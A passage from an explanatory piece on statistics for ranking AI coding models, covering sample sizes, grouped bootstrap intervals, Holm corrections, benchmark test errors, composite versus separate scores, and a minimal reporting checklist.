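where D is the share of tasks on which the two models disagree. If they disagree on 20% of tasks, detecting a five-point difference takes about 630 tasks, and a two-point difference takes nearly 4,000. Running each model several times on the same tasks helps up to a point. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

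An analysis that treats ten answers to one question as independent gives margins of error that are too narrow. The same applies to variants of one task. The Last Secure Code Benchmark has 450 tasks but only 150 vulnerabilities, each in three sizes. The remedy is to resample whole groups in the bootstrap, which here means drawing vulnerabilities at random instead of tasks. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples by group. Mistakes like these seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing in which typical evaluation software gave standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A published margin of four points should then be 7 to 10.

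Comparing many models also makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and if all thirteen were equally good, about four pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% cutoff. Corrections such as Holm's method require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. After this correction, Siddeeq and colleagues found significant differences in correctness for 12 of their 21 pairs of models. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each solved 183 of the 185 tasks, and each solved the two that the other missed.

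These margins don't cover errors in the tests. Siddeeq and colleagues audited their own benchmark and regraded 1,890 stored programs with the repaired tests. The verdict changed for 9% of the programs, about equally in both directions, so the average pass rate hardly moved. But the gap between the best and worst models doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

### One number or several?

The main argument for a single score is that people will rank the models anyway. A reader who sees five columns is likely to sort by the first, usually the pass rate, and so give it a weight of 100%. An explicit formula at least shows the weights, so others can dispute them. Including security in the score also gives model developers a reason to improve security, and a single score can order models that a profile of separate scores leaves unranked.

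Siddeeq and colleagues decided against a composite because any weighting would encode a preference that the data can't justify. Kadam also keeps the four criteria separate. A weighted average lets a high score on one criterion hide a dangerous score on another, and it doesn't show a developer what to fix. It also gives everyone the same ranking, although a bank's payment system and a script that someone will run once call for different weights. The order may also depend on a detail that few readers will notice, as with changes to SWE-fficiency's scoring rule.

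The arguments against a single score mostly apply to averages. A gate also produces one number, but it only requires a team to decide which requirements a program must meet, which is usually easier than deciding how many slow programs one insecure program is worth. For most purposes, a gate on the essential requirements, reported beside the full profile, is the better default. A weighted average makes sense when someone has a particular use in mind and can justify the weights.

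### A minimal report

Most of the problems above come from missing information, and the following would be enough for a reader to check a ranking or replace it with another:

1. The use that the ranking is for, and the requirement for each criterion, chosen before anyone sees the results.
2. The number of programs with each combination of results, as in the first table for A and B. Readers can calculate any gate, conditional score or weighted average from it, but they can't recover it from separate totals.
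3. Conditional scores with the number of programs behind each one, beside the scores on all tasks and on the tasks that every model solved.
4. For any composite, the weights, the scales, the ranking with each part left out, and the weight at which the leading models change places. A do-nothing program such as D from the shop example should go through the same formula, and if it scores well, the formula is wrong.
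5. Paired 95% intervals that resample whole groups of related tasks, with a correction for the number of comparisons. Models that the data can't separate should share a rank.
6. The exact model versions, prompts, harnesses, numbers of attempts, token limits and costs, and whether the tasks are newer than the models' training data. Kadam also recommends several runs with different random seeds.
7. At least one measurement of each quality by a tool that played no part in producing or selecting the code.
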